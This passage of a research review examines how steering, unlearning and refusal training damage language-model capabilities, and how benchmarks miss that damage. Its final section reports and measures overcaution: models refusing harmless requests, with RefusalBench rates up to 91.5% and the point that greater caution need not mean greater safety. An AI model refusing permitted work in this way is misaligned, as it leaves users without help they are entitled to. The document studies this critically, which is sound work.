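Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points in the smaller model and 12.1 in the larger one compared with no steering, and by 19.9 and 13.5 points compared with prompting. The 14 responses to each question are not independent, so the effective sample size in each condition is closer to the 171 questions than to the 2,394 responses. Even an unpaired test on 171 questions would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the losses are real.

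The averages hide large differences between goals. On the 8B model, steering towards "concise", "diplomatic" or "persuasive" left accuracy at about 61 percent. Exam answers are already fairly diplomatic, so these goals may have required little change. Steering towards "humorous" reduced accuracy to 32.2 percent and coherence to 1.4. Steering towards "educational" reduced accuracy the most, to 24.7 percent, about the level of random guessing among four options. On the 70B model, steering towards "motivational" reduced accuracy to 36.3 percent.

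Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance, and they attribute the damage mainly to the way steering intervenes rather than to the behaviours themselves. The first conclusion is reasonable for someone choosing between the two tools as supplied. The second is less secure because prompting barely changed behaviour, raising the behaviour score by 0.02 points on the 70B model, and an intervention with so little effect should do little damage. They also tested only Auto Steer's default strength, so a weaker setting might have kept some of the behaviour with much less damage.

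### Does lost coherence predict lost accuracy?

Auto Steer reduced both coherence and accuracy, and Sprejer and colleagues argue that losing coherence directly predicts losing reasoning ability. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and a correct answer was 0.302 for the 8B model and 0.307 for the 70B model, which means the two measures share about 9 percent of their variance.

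A correlation of 0.30 can accompany a large difference in accuracy between coherent and incoherent responses. If half the responses were coherent, and 80 percent of those were right compared with 52 percent of the incoherent half, the correlation would be 0.30. An evaluator guessing whether a particular response was right would still say "yes" in both cases, so knowing its coherence would not help. In the real data, very low scores were more informative than this. Responses with a coherence near 1 were right only 30 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for those with a 5, so 10 to 30 percent of the most coherent responses were still wrong.

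Part of the correlation comes from the scoring rule. The models had to put their final choice in an answer tag, and a response without a valid tag counted as wrong. Missing tags were strongly associated with incoherence, as one would expect when a model gets stuck in a loop. If 35 of every 100 incoherent responses in the example above had no tag, the 52 correct ones would all be among the other 65. That is an accuracy of 80 percent, the same as for the coherent responses. The whole correlation would then come from failures to answer, which are still a loss in performance, and none of it from worse reasoning in the finished answers. The paper doesn't report how many tags were missing, so it isn't clear how closely the real data match this example.

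The correlations also pool all four conditions. Auto Steer lowers both scores, which creates a correlation even if coherence and accuracy are unrelated within each condition. Based on the averages in the table, differences between conditions can contribute at most 0.16 of the 0.302 correlation for the 8B model and 0.14 of the 0.307 for the 70B model. The remainder, at least 0.14 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 70B model, or roughly half in each case, must come from differences within conditions. Sprejer and colleagues write that the pattern holds across methods and goals, but they report only the pooled correlations.

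Question difficulty probably explains some of that remainder, since a hard question can make even an unsteered model ramble and then choose the wrong letter. Every question appeared in every condition, so the existing data could settle this. An evaluator would calculate how much steering lowered coherence on each question and check whether larger drops more often turned a right answer into a wrong one.

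Coherence and accuracy correlate much more strongly when averaged within each condition than they do across single responses. The correlation between the averages is 0.98 for the 8B model and 0.99 for the 70B model. Each figure is based on only four conditions, three of which differ mainly in how much damage Auto Steer did. Still, a large drop in average coherence is a good reason to expect lower accuracy on tasks that require written reasoning.

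### How MMLU scores can stay level

Other experiments on steering found almost no change in MMLU. Izawa and colleagues found that scores stayed level even where the models' prose had collapsed. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five steering methods to make four small models refuse fewer harmless requests. They measured MMLU, the perplexity of the models' answers to ordinary instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and method, a trained steering vector on Qwen-2.5-7B, had a statistically significant loss. MMLU accuracy fell from 62 to 33 percent, GSM8K accuracy from 19 to 2 percent, and perplexity rose from 3.8 to 16.0.

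Goyal and Daumé say that the models largely kept their general abilities otherwise, but this may be slightly generous. Two methods lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 7 and 8 points, more than twice the standard error of about 3 points for a difference measured on 500 questions. GSM8K could not reveal a loss in Gemma-2-2B, which scored 0 percent even before steering because it did not follow the required answer format. Under more lenient grading, the steered and unsteered versions again differed little.

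The scores may have stayed level because the steering was weak. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that training confines a model's hidden states to a typical region, and that capability falls as steering pushes them further from it. If the decline is slow at first, weak steering would leave most answers unchanged. Goyal and Daumé chose strengths that balanced reducing needless refusals against still refusing harmful requests, which tends to exclude extreme settings. Auto Steer's default strength, by contrast, halved the 8B model's coherence score.

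Results from *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also suggest that a score that stays level can be a sign of weak steering. The benchmark fixes one steering strength for each method and sets separate pass marks for control of the target behaviour, preservation of general ability, and robustness to prompt changes. On the refusal task, contrastive activation addition passed the ability test on all four models but failed the control test on all of them. It did have some effect. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, it raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77, less than the 0.15 gain required to pass.

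The change in accuracy also depends on the method. This table shows the change, in percentage points, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on RACE and GLUE (two sets of language-comprehension tasks), MMLU, and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions). Each figure is an average over eight steering targets.

| Steering vector | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between examples (contrastive activation addition) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
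| Direction from a trained classifier (ITI) | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |

With PCA, accuracy on GLUE rose while accuracy on the other three benchmarks fell by 14 to 20 points, so testing only GLUE would have shown an improvement. PCA also worsened control on the hallucination task, where it reduced the same model's share of target answers from 58 to 28 percent.

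Figures like these make it hard to give a single number for how much steering reduces performance. A 2024 estimate was that steering can reduce a model's performance as much as halving its pre-training compute would. This is a useful early warning that the loss can be large, but in Ding and colleagues' experiments the loss on MMLU ranged from 0 to 14 points within one model.

In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, the prose broke down while MMLU scores held, so weak steering can't explain their result. The answer format is a more likely explanation. A model that can no longer write a paragraph may still rank four letters correctly, but Sprejer and colleagues' models had to write out their reasoning before answering.

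### Protecting three exams and losing a fourth

The best evidence that the format matters comes from *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which held multiple-choice scores steady while steering four models of seven or eight billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, 56 combinations in all. For each combination, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour, provided that accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points on MMLU, on science questions (ARC-Challenge), or on choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday situation (HellaSwag). The limit applied to the pessimistic end of each 95 percent confidence interval. In 55 of the 56 combinations, some strength above zero met it.

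At those settings the models lost an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, where they had to write out their solutions. Held-out perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63 percent. Steering strength correlated more closely with the rise in log-perplexity (Spearman correlation of 0.82) than with the loss on GSM8K (0.57). Held-out perplexity, which takes little compute to calculate, may therefore be a useful early sign of damage even when exam scores seem unaffected.

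The GSM8K figure is reported to two decimals but is less precise than that, because the test had only 64 questions, each worth 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear loss individually. Choosing settings on one set of questions also favours those that scored well on it by chance. When Raj repeated the three multiple-choice tests with new questions, 11 of the 55 settings no longer met the limit, so some of the loss in mathematics may come from settings that were less safe than they first appeared. Goyal and Daumé's results are another reason for caution, because apart from the one damaged model, their changes on GSM8K ranged from −4 to +7 points. Raj chose the strongest steering that the limits allowed, which may explain the difference.

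Raj also had the models write free answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. For Llama 3.1, 12 of the 72 prompts led to at least one answer that had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Seven came from steering away from refusal and five from steering towards hallucination. A multiple-choice test can't detect this fault because it doesn't require the model to end an answer. Raj removed the 12 prompts before a judge rated the rest. That was sensible for measuring behaviour, but an evaluator measuring lost capability should count them as failures.

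No experiment described here tests the same steered model on the same questions in both formats, first reading the letter probabilities and then requiring written reasoning. Such an experiment would separate the effect of the format from differences in subject and difficulty. Yang and colleagues come fairly close, because they test the same steered models on MMLU, reading answers from probabilities, and on easy mathematics problems, grading written solutions. But the questions differ, and mathematics may be easier to disrupt than recall of facts.

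### Losses next to the target

General benchmarks also omit abilities closely related to the one being steered. Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer questions from a short accompanying passage even when it contradicted what they had learned in training, as a user who supplies an updated document would want. The steered models followed the passage more often, kept their general abilities, and could still answer from memory when there was no passage. But irrelevant passages misled them more easily, which MMLU can't reveal because its questions come without misleading documents. Goyal and Daumé also found that steering against needless refusals can weaken a model's safeguards without general benchmarks showing it.

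Ding and colleagues checked whether steering still worked when the prompt changed. The most damaging change was encoding the questions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The average probability of the target answer fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 for both methods they report, on all four models and both tasks. They interpret this as a sign that the steering is brittle. But guessing between two answer options would give 0.5, so the models may simply have failed to decode the questions.

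English tests can understate the damage to answers in other languages. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength in English and used it unchanged in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the target concept usually appeared about as often as in English. But answers lost more relevance to the question than in English for 11 of 13 methods, and more fluency for 9. With the simple difference-of-averages vector, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 2. A language model judged these results, and such judges are less well tested outside English.

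### Prompting as the standard to beat

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. They scaled the damage on each of their eleven measures to that measure's full range, then took the average. No method that steers hidden states expressed the target concept more strongly than their main prompting method without also causing more damage on average. The table shows part of this comparison for the nine-billion-parameter model on English prompts, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 2.

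| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

This tests prompting more fairly than Sprejer and colleagues did, because the prompts here had a substantial effect. The simple vector was worse than prompting on all three scores. Heyman and Vandeputte's method had a stronger effect than prompting but did more damage, so the choice between them depends on how much a user values the extra 0.33 points.

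On the smaller Gemma, weak steering with some vectors raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect of a generic small disturbance would not depend on its direction like this, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the added concept interacts with the ability being tested. Average accuracy over many target concepts can therefore stay level because gains from some vectors offset losses from others.

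### Coherent summaries with invented facts

Summarization tests whether a model can write at length and keep to the facts. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5.

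Quality fell substantially once the steering strength exceeded 2 in either direction. At first, the models invented facts that suited the target. Steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts were more common when steering sentiment than when steering reading level, which a model can change without changing what it reports. Larger models withstood stronger steering.

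Because of this order of events, a drop in coherence can come too late to warn of lost accuracy. Suppose a model steered towards positive sentiment summarizes the court case from the earlier test answers as "The court fined the firm. The firm appealed the ruling. The ruling was overturned and the staff celebrated." If the source never mentions the staff, the last clause is false, but the summary is still fluent and coherent. A coherence judge that doesn't see the source has no reason to lower its score. The model may invent facts at several weaker steering settings before the text starts to loop and the score falls.

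Braun and colleagues describe the two stages from examples they read and don't report how often each occurred. Their automatic measures included overlap with a reference summary, which falls both when a model invents facts and when it adopts the tone the steering was meant to produce. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator would have to check each claim in the summary against the source.

Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but in the smaller models it generally changed them less than steering did. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance, because an encouraging prompt allowed weaker steering to achieve the same effect. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a prompt shifted sentiment about as far as 1.5 without one. Sprejer and colleagues found a similar benefit in their 8B model, where adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved behaviour, coherence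 and accuracy. Accuracy with the combination was still 11 points lower than with no steering, probably because they left Auto Steer at its default strength instead of using the prompt to reduce it.

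## Unlearning: separating intended forgetting from damage

If steering makes a model give a wrong or garbled answer, that is a loss whatever the question. After unlearning, whether such an answer is a loss depends on the question, because the model is supposed to fail on the forget set. But it can fail there either because it no longer knows the answer or because it can no longer write one.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give an example from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On a question about the risk of obtaining virus particles, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the right answer, B. After unlearning with either Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) or RMU, it chose D, so the two methods look equally successful. But when the models had to write an answer, the NPO version repeated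 "@nate" and the RMU version wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

Unlearning aims for neither reply. Ideally, the model would behave like one trained only on the retain set, which would write a normal sentence even about a subject absent from its training data. Wrong answers on the forget set are therefore intended, but broken text there is damage. Both count as damage on closely related knowledge, the retain set and general tasks. Averaging scores over all of these makes it hard to tell intended forgetting from damage.

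### From lower probabilities to gibberish

Gradient ascent pushes harder as the model forgets. Each training step lowers the raw score of a forget-set token, which the model converts into the token's probability p, by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor rises from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.999 when p is 0.001. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), gradient ascent made the model's loss on retained text explode within tens of steps. The model's usefulness score fell to 0.000, and its output turned to noise.

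When the method lowers the right token's probability, the probability of other tokens must rise, but the method doesn't specify which ones. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked at the first token that unlearned models produced on biosecurity questions. After gradient ascent or NPO, a few rare or irrelevant tokens had very high scores. A model that scores the same token far above the others in almost any context will keep repeating it, which would explain the loops.

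The same distortion can make a model look honest about what it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, meaning "I don't know", and models unlearned by these methods chose it very often. The models still chose E when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2 percent of the time and the weather sentence 17.7 percent, both close to the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

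RMU works on the hidden state h instead. It trains the model to minimize

average ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over forget text + γ × average ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over retain text

Here u is a fixed random vector, c sets its length, h₀ is the original model's hidden state, and γ balances the two goals. The result resembles steering that turns on when the text is similar to the forget set. Neither term can fall below zero, so training can't lower the loss indefinitely, and the second term keeps the model close to its original state on other text. In Gu and colleagues' tests, an RMU model asked about Vioxx, a withdrawn painkiller, invented a description, while an NPO model repeated tokens. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares random choices of u with vectors for meaningful concepts and reports that the concept vectors lead to more coherent and grammatical answers on the forget set.

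### How benchmarks score what remains

The main unlearning benchmarks date from 2024, and many later papers amend them. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then had them forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. They measured the damage on three sets of questions, each less closely related to the forgotten material: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. When they unlearned 5 percent of the authors with gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated most, and answers about world facts hardly deteriorated at all. Other runs produced gibberish on every set after two passes through the data, including an answer about an author's future that ended "behind running running running".

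At each distance, Maini and colleagues calculate three scores from 0 to 1:

- the probability of the right answer, adjusted for length or compared with wrong options
- ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model's written answer contains in the same order
- a truth score, 1 − R or 0 if that is negative, where R is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a reworded right answer

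"Model utility" is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which is 9 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If eight scores are 0.6 and one is 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.54, but

9 / (8/0.6 + 1/0.05) = 0.27

Maini and colleagues chose this mean so that good scores couldn't hide a very bad one. The drawback is that the lowest score affects the result disproportionately. Raising the 0.05 to 0.10 lifts the result to 0.39, whereas raising one of the 0.6 scores to a perfect 1 lifts it only to 0.28.

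Unlearning can appear to improve a model. *TULIP* (2026) cites a Llama-3.1-8B model whose utility was 0.627 before unlearning and 0.690 after. It argues that shifts in the probability scores can cause such gains while the written answers stay the same or get worse. If eight of the nine scores stay at 0.7, raising the ninth from 0.35 to 0.65 is enough to raise utility from 0.63 to 0.69. Some gains could be real, though, because many methods also train the model on the retain set during unlearning.

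*TULIP* uses only the average ROUGE-L recall instead. This at least requires the model to generate text, but the score depends on an answer's wording as well as its content. One reference answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The same sentence ending in "Romance" is false but matches eight of the ten words, so it scores 0.8. Recall also doesn't penalize extra text, so an answer that repeats the reference and then loops endlessly scores 1.

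The other benchmarks have different gaps. The table's descriptions of MUSE and WMDP come from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), and its description of RWKU comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025).

| Benchmark | Material to forget | How it scores capability cost | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Harmonic mean of nine scores | Broken text on the forget set, lost reasoning |
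| MUSE | News articles or books | Word overlap on questions about retained material | Broken text on the forget set, lost reasoning |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | General benchmarks such as MMLU | Broken prose, if the tests are multiple-choice |
| RWKU | Famous people | Reasoning, truthfulness, factual and general knowledge, and n-gram entropy of answers to general instructions | Broken text on the forget set, bad grammar |

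TOFU and MUSE also begin unlearning with a model that is already damaged. Both first fine-tune the model on the material to be unlearned, and Fan and colleagues found that this step alone substantially lowered scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Comparing the final model with the fine-tuned one correctly measures the damage from unlearning, but it underestimates how much worse the final model is than the original.

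### Checking fluency on the forget set

Dorna and colleagues detect broken text in answers to the forget set with a gibberish classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a text is normal language. They then take the harmonic mean of the classifier's average score and TOFU's utility, which is itself a harmonic mean of nine scores. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses the same classifier but includes its score as a tenth in TOFU's harmonic mean. If the nine scores are all 0.6 and the classifier's score is 0.05, the first formula gives 0.09 and the second 0.29, before any rescaling.

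The classifier is most informative when researchers report it separately. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies it to answers to 400 forget-set questions, and also reports the refusal rate and the share of the most common four-word sequence. No version of the model refused. With stronger unlearning, the forgetting score rose quickly and then levelled off while coherence kept falling, so the setting with the best forgetting score was not the most coherent. Any answer that differs from the original raises the forgetting score, including gibberish. The damage was confined to the forget-set questions, where TOFU's nine scores would not have detected it.

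Other researchers use a judge, which in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) rates each answer from 0 to 5 on naturalness and on how far its meaning is from the forgotten answer. Gibberish should score low on naturalness, but a polite refusal and a confident falsehood should both score well on both scales, so the ratings can't distinguish them.

A model can also score low on remembering and still reveal what it was meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model whose probability for a forgotten answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and whose word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Its new answer, "She mainly writes in English", still gave away the fact.

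### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues ran the most systematic test of unlearning metrics. They trained 30 small Llama models on the facts in the forget set, in several wordings, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A good metric should score the first group higher, so they measured the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group outscores one from the second. A random metric would get 0.5. The truth ratio got 0.95 and ordinary ROUGE got 0.79.

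They then used about 400 unlearned models to check whether each metric's result held up after 4-bit quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and after brief retraining on the forgotten material. Extraction strength did best overall. It depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. A model that needs the first 4 tokens of a 10-token answer scores 0.6.

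These results apply to models that still work. None of the first 60 models had gone through unlearning, and the second test excluded any model that had lost more than 20 percent of its utility. A model that writes only gibberish can't complete any answer, so its extraction strength is 0, the best possible result for forgetting. All twelve metrics in the test measure remembering, and Dorna and colleagues didn't test the utility score or the gibberish classifier in the same way.

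Their ranking of eight unlearning methods depends heavily on whether the overall score includes privacy. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, came last with 0.009 when privacy was included and first with 0.87 when it was not. The privacy score measures whether the unlearned model treats the forgotten text as a model that had never seen it would. Gradient difference had pushed the text's probabilities far below what such a model would assign, so a score designed to detect leaks penalized it for forgetting too much.

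### Do the measures rank methods alike?

Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was similar after NPO (0.36) and RMU (0.32), so the two methods caused about the same amount of forgetting. The table shows what the models retained, with Dorna and colleagues' TOFU result in the last row.

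| Test | Material forgotten | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice | Biosecurity | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA, multiple-choice | Biosecurity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| IFEval, following instructions | Biosecurity | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K, written mathematics | Biosecurity | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| TOFU utility with forget-set fluency | Invented authors | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The order is the same on the first four tests, but the difference is small on the exams, while the NPO model's results on the written tasks show that it had become useless. (The comparison leaves out the original Qwen model, so the figures measure the gap between the methods, not how much either one damaged the model.) Exams do sometimes detect the damage. In another of Fan and colleagues' experiments, MMLU accuracy was 0.46 after NPO and 0.60 after RMU, which fits poorly with their summary that the two kinds of method preserve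 similar multiple-choice performance.

The last row reverses the order. Dorna and colleagues used a model with only one billion parameters, tried 27 settings for each method, and kept the one that best balanced forgetting and utility. Their score also excludes mathematics. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. The strength of the unlearning may matter as much as the method, as it does in steering.

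*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists perplexity among the most common measures of utility. But unlearning is usually meant to raise perplexity on the forget set, so only perplexity on other text can rank methods by damage. No published study seems to report held-out perplexity, a fluency score and written-task accuracy for the same range of unlearned models, so it is still unknown whether the three rank methods the same way.

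### Reasoning models that never finish

Unlearning can damage a reasoning model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, removed hazardous knowledge from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). RMU reduced accuracy significantly, and NPO reduced it to zero on all three tests. The forgetting was also incomplete, since 19.7 percent of the reasoning texts from an 8-billion-parameter model treated with RMU still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one.

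Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, also pushes the model's hidden states towards random vectors when it reasons about the forget set, while training it on worked mathematics to protect its general reasoning. They report that R²MU preserves reasoning performance. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested R²MU on questions about forgotten authors and found that the model's reasoning collapsed on 95 to 100 percent of them. The model typically fell into a loop and never finished reasoning or gave an answer.

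Both results can be true, because one concerns mathematics and science and the other concerns the forget set. The collapse still counts as damage, because unlearning was meant to remove only a fact and the model also lost the ability to end a reply. A user who asks about the forgotten author has to wait until a length limit stops the text. Some evidence suggests that the damage can also spread. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in models that also process images, R²MU severely reduced general reasoning and often left the model repeating "wait".

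Maccoby and Wang's alternative does not change the weights. A classifier checks the reasoning sentence by sentence, and at the first leak the system cuts the text and inserts a learned vector that leads the model to refuse. They report no collapses. Questions that never trigger the classifier get the original model's answer, so any loss on retained knowledge comes from false alarms. However, the forgotten knowledge is only hidden and remains in the model. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, instead change the weights by training the model to write coherent reasoning that reaches no conclusion. This balanced forgetting and utility better than earlier kinds of refusal.

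### "I don't know", a false answer or gibberish

Dorna and colleagues' comparison includes methods that aim for or risk each of these outcomes. In the table, forgetting is scored from 0 to 1, and a model never trained on the forget set scores 0.31. Utility is relative to the model before unlearning and includes fluency on the forget set.

| Method | Training goal on forget-set questions | Forgetting | Utility |
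|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | Plausible false answers | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the right answer | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| IdkNLL | Write "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gradient difference | Make the right answer ever less probable | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Unlearning with false answers and unlearning with refusals each reduced performance by 5 percent at similar levels of forgetting. Gradient difference, the method most prone to gibberish, reduced it by 21 percent. It also caused far more forgetting than necessary, so a gentler setting might have done less damage. IdkNLL did little damage mainly because it caused very little forgetting.

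Training a model to refuse doesn't reliably preserve its utility, however. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), one version of "I don't know" training left Llama-3.1-8B with a TOFU utility of 73.7 percent after it forgot 1 percent of the authors, but 0 after it forgot 5 percent. A model that says "I don't know" about everybody would score 0 even if it wrote fluently. Another version, IDK+AP, which also trains the model to prefer normal answers to refusals on the retain set, kept 72.7 percent. But on WMDP, Fan and colleagues ranked IDK+AP last of the twelve methods for forgetting and utility combined. According to *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), models given gradient ascent or plain "I don't know" training forgot more over successive unlearning requests only because they were collapsing as a whole.

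A refusal may also conceal knowledge that is still there. Gu and colleagues found that IDK+AP often refused biosecurity questions in conversation but still answered many of them correctly in multiple-choice form. They also asked models that had refused whether they were really sure they didn't know:

| Method | Refused at first | Still refused or confirmed not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
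| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa, the paper's own method, pushes the model's hidden states towards those it has when it refuses, instead of training it on a particular sentence. The follow-up question is a weak test because a plain "yes" counts as consistent, so a model that agrees with everything would pass.

Whether fluent but false answers are acceptable after unlearning depends on its purpose. A model that had never seen the forget set might well invent an answer, so a false answer can fit the definition of unlearning. Gu and colleagues object that false answers mislead users more than an admission of ignorance does, which matters most in subjects such as medicine. The only advantage of gibberish is that readers can tell something is wrong. It differs from what a model that had never seen the forget set would write, and in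 several of these experiments it came with losses far beyond the forget set.

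## Refusal training: fluent refusals and weaker reasoning

Most measures of writing quality miss the failure in answer C from the court-case examples, "I can't help with that request". It is grammatical, contains no contradictions and uses a stock phrase that language models predict easily. Suppose refusal training makes a model decline 20 of 100 harmless requests, and a coherence judge gives its ordinary answers 92 out of 100 and its refusals 95. The average rises by 0.6 points, so the paired comparison shows a small gain even though the model refused a fifth of the requests.

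Accuracy tests can also miss needless refusals. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words in them, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39 percent of them after training on refusals with reasons, and with 71 percent after training on the reasons alone. Average accuracy on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, was almost the same, at 54.1 and 53.3 percent. Exam questions seldom resemble those in XSTest, so they rarely trigger a needless refusal.

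### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Evaluators therefore measure over-refusal separately, on prompts that a model ought to answer:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / harmless prompts asked

The capability loss is the changed model's refusal rate on safe prompts minus the unchanged model's. XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000. Many evaluators use only some of these prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A language model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count towards the rate.

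Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't" takes fewer resources. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked by hand 67 replies that such a filter had flagged and found that 63 were real refusals. The other four were proper answers with the phrase in the middle. A filter can also miss refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) compared one with a panel of judge models on 150 prompts. They disagreed on four, and each time the filter had missed a hedged refusal.

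The table gives some rates from 2026. RefusalBench contains requests for help with protein design, and its harmless prompts concern ordinary human proteins. *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses harmless questions close to the boundary of what models should refuse. The last four rows come from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), which used 2,885 harmless prompts.

| Test | Model | Harmless prompts refused |
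|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% |
| RefusalBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% |
| RefusalBench | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |
| RefusalBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% |
| RefusalBench | Grok 4.20 | 3.0% |
| SSP-Bench | Qwen 3.5 family | 16–22% |
| Ri and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 44.9% |
| Ri and colleagues | Phi-4-Reasoning | 38.5% |
| Ri and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 21.2% |
| Ri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 6.0% |

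None of these figures measures the harm done by refusal training, because none compares a model before and after the training. The RefusalBench rates also include refusals from any filters that the companies run around their models, so training may not have caused all the refusals. The rates also depend on which prompts are used. In SSP-Bench, scores on XSTest had a weak negative correlation with scores on the benchmark's own over-refusal questions (Kendall's τ of −0.16).

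Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Across all 19 models in RefusalBench, 20 percent of replies to harmless prompts were refusals. Counting replies that left out substantial parts of the answer raised the figure to 38 percent.

A model can become more cautious without becoming safer. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every RefusalBench prompt about toxins and the most dangerous pathogens, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on the toxin and pathogen prompts, which gives 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.23 for Opus 4.7.

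### The safety tax

Refusal training can also make a model worse at questions it still tries to answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Tax*, using models that had reasoning training before refusal training. Their main model, s1.1-32B, was made by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model, on worked solutions. They then trained all of its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. Training on the shorter replies took about ten minutes on eight processors.

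They compared two kinds of reply. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the answer follows several paragraphs of reasoning about the request. They tested the models on AIME 2024 and MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA (science) and 1,000 harmful requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
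|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, and the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful answers. These averages are rough because AIME has just 30 problems but counts as much as MATH500, which has 500.

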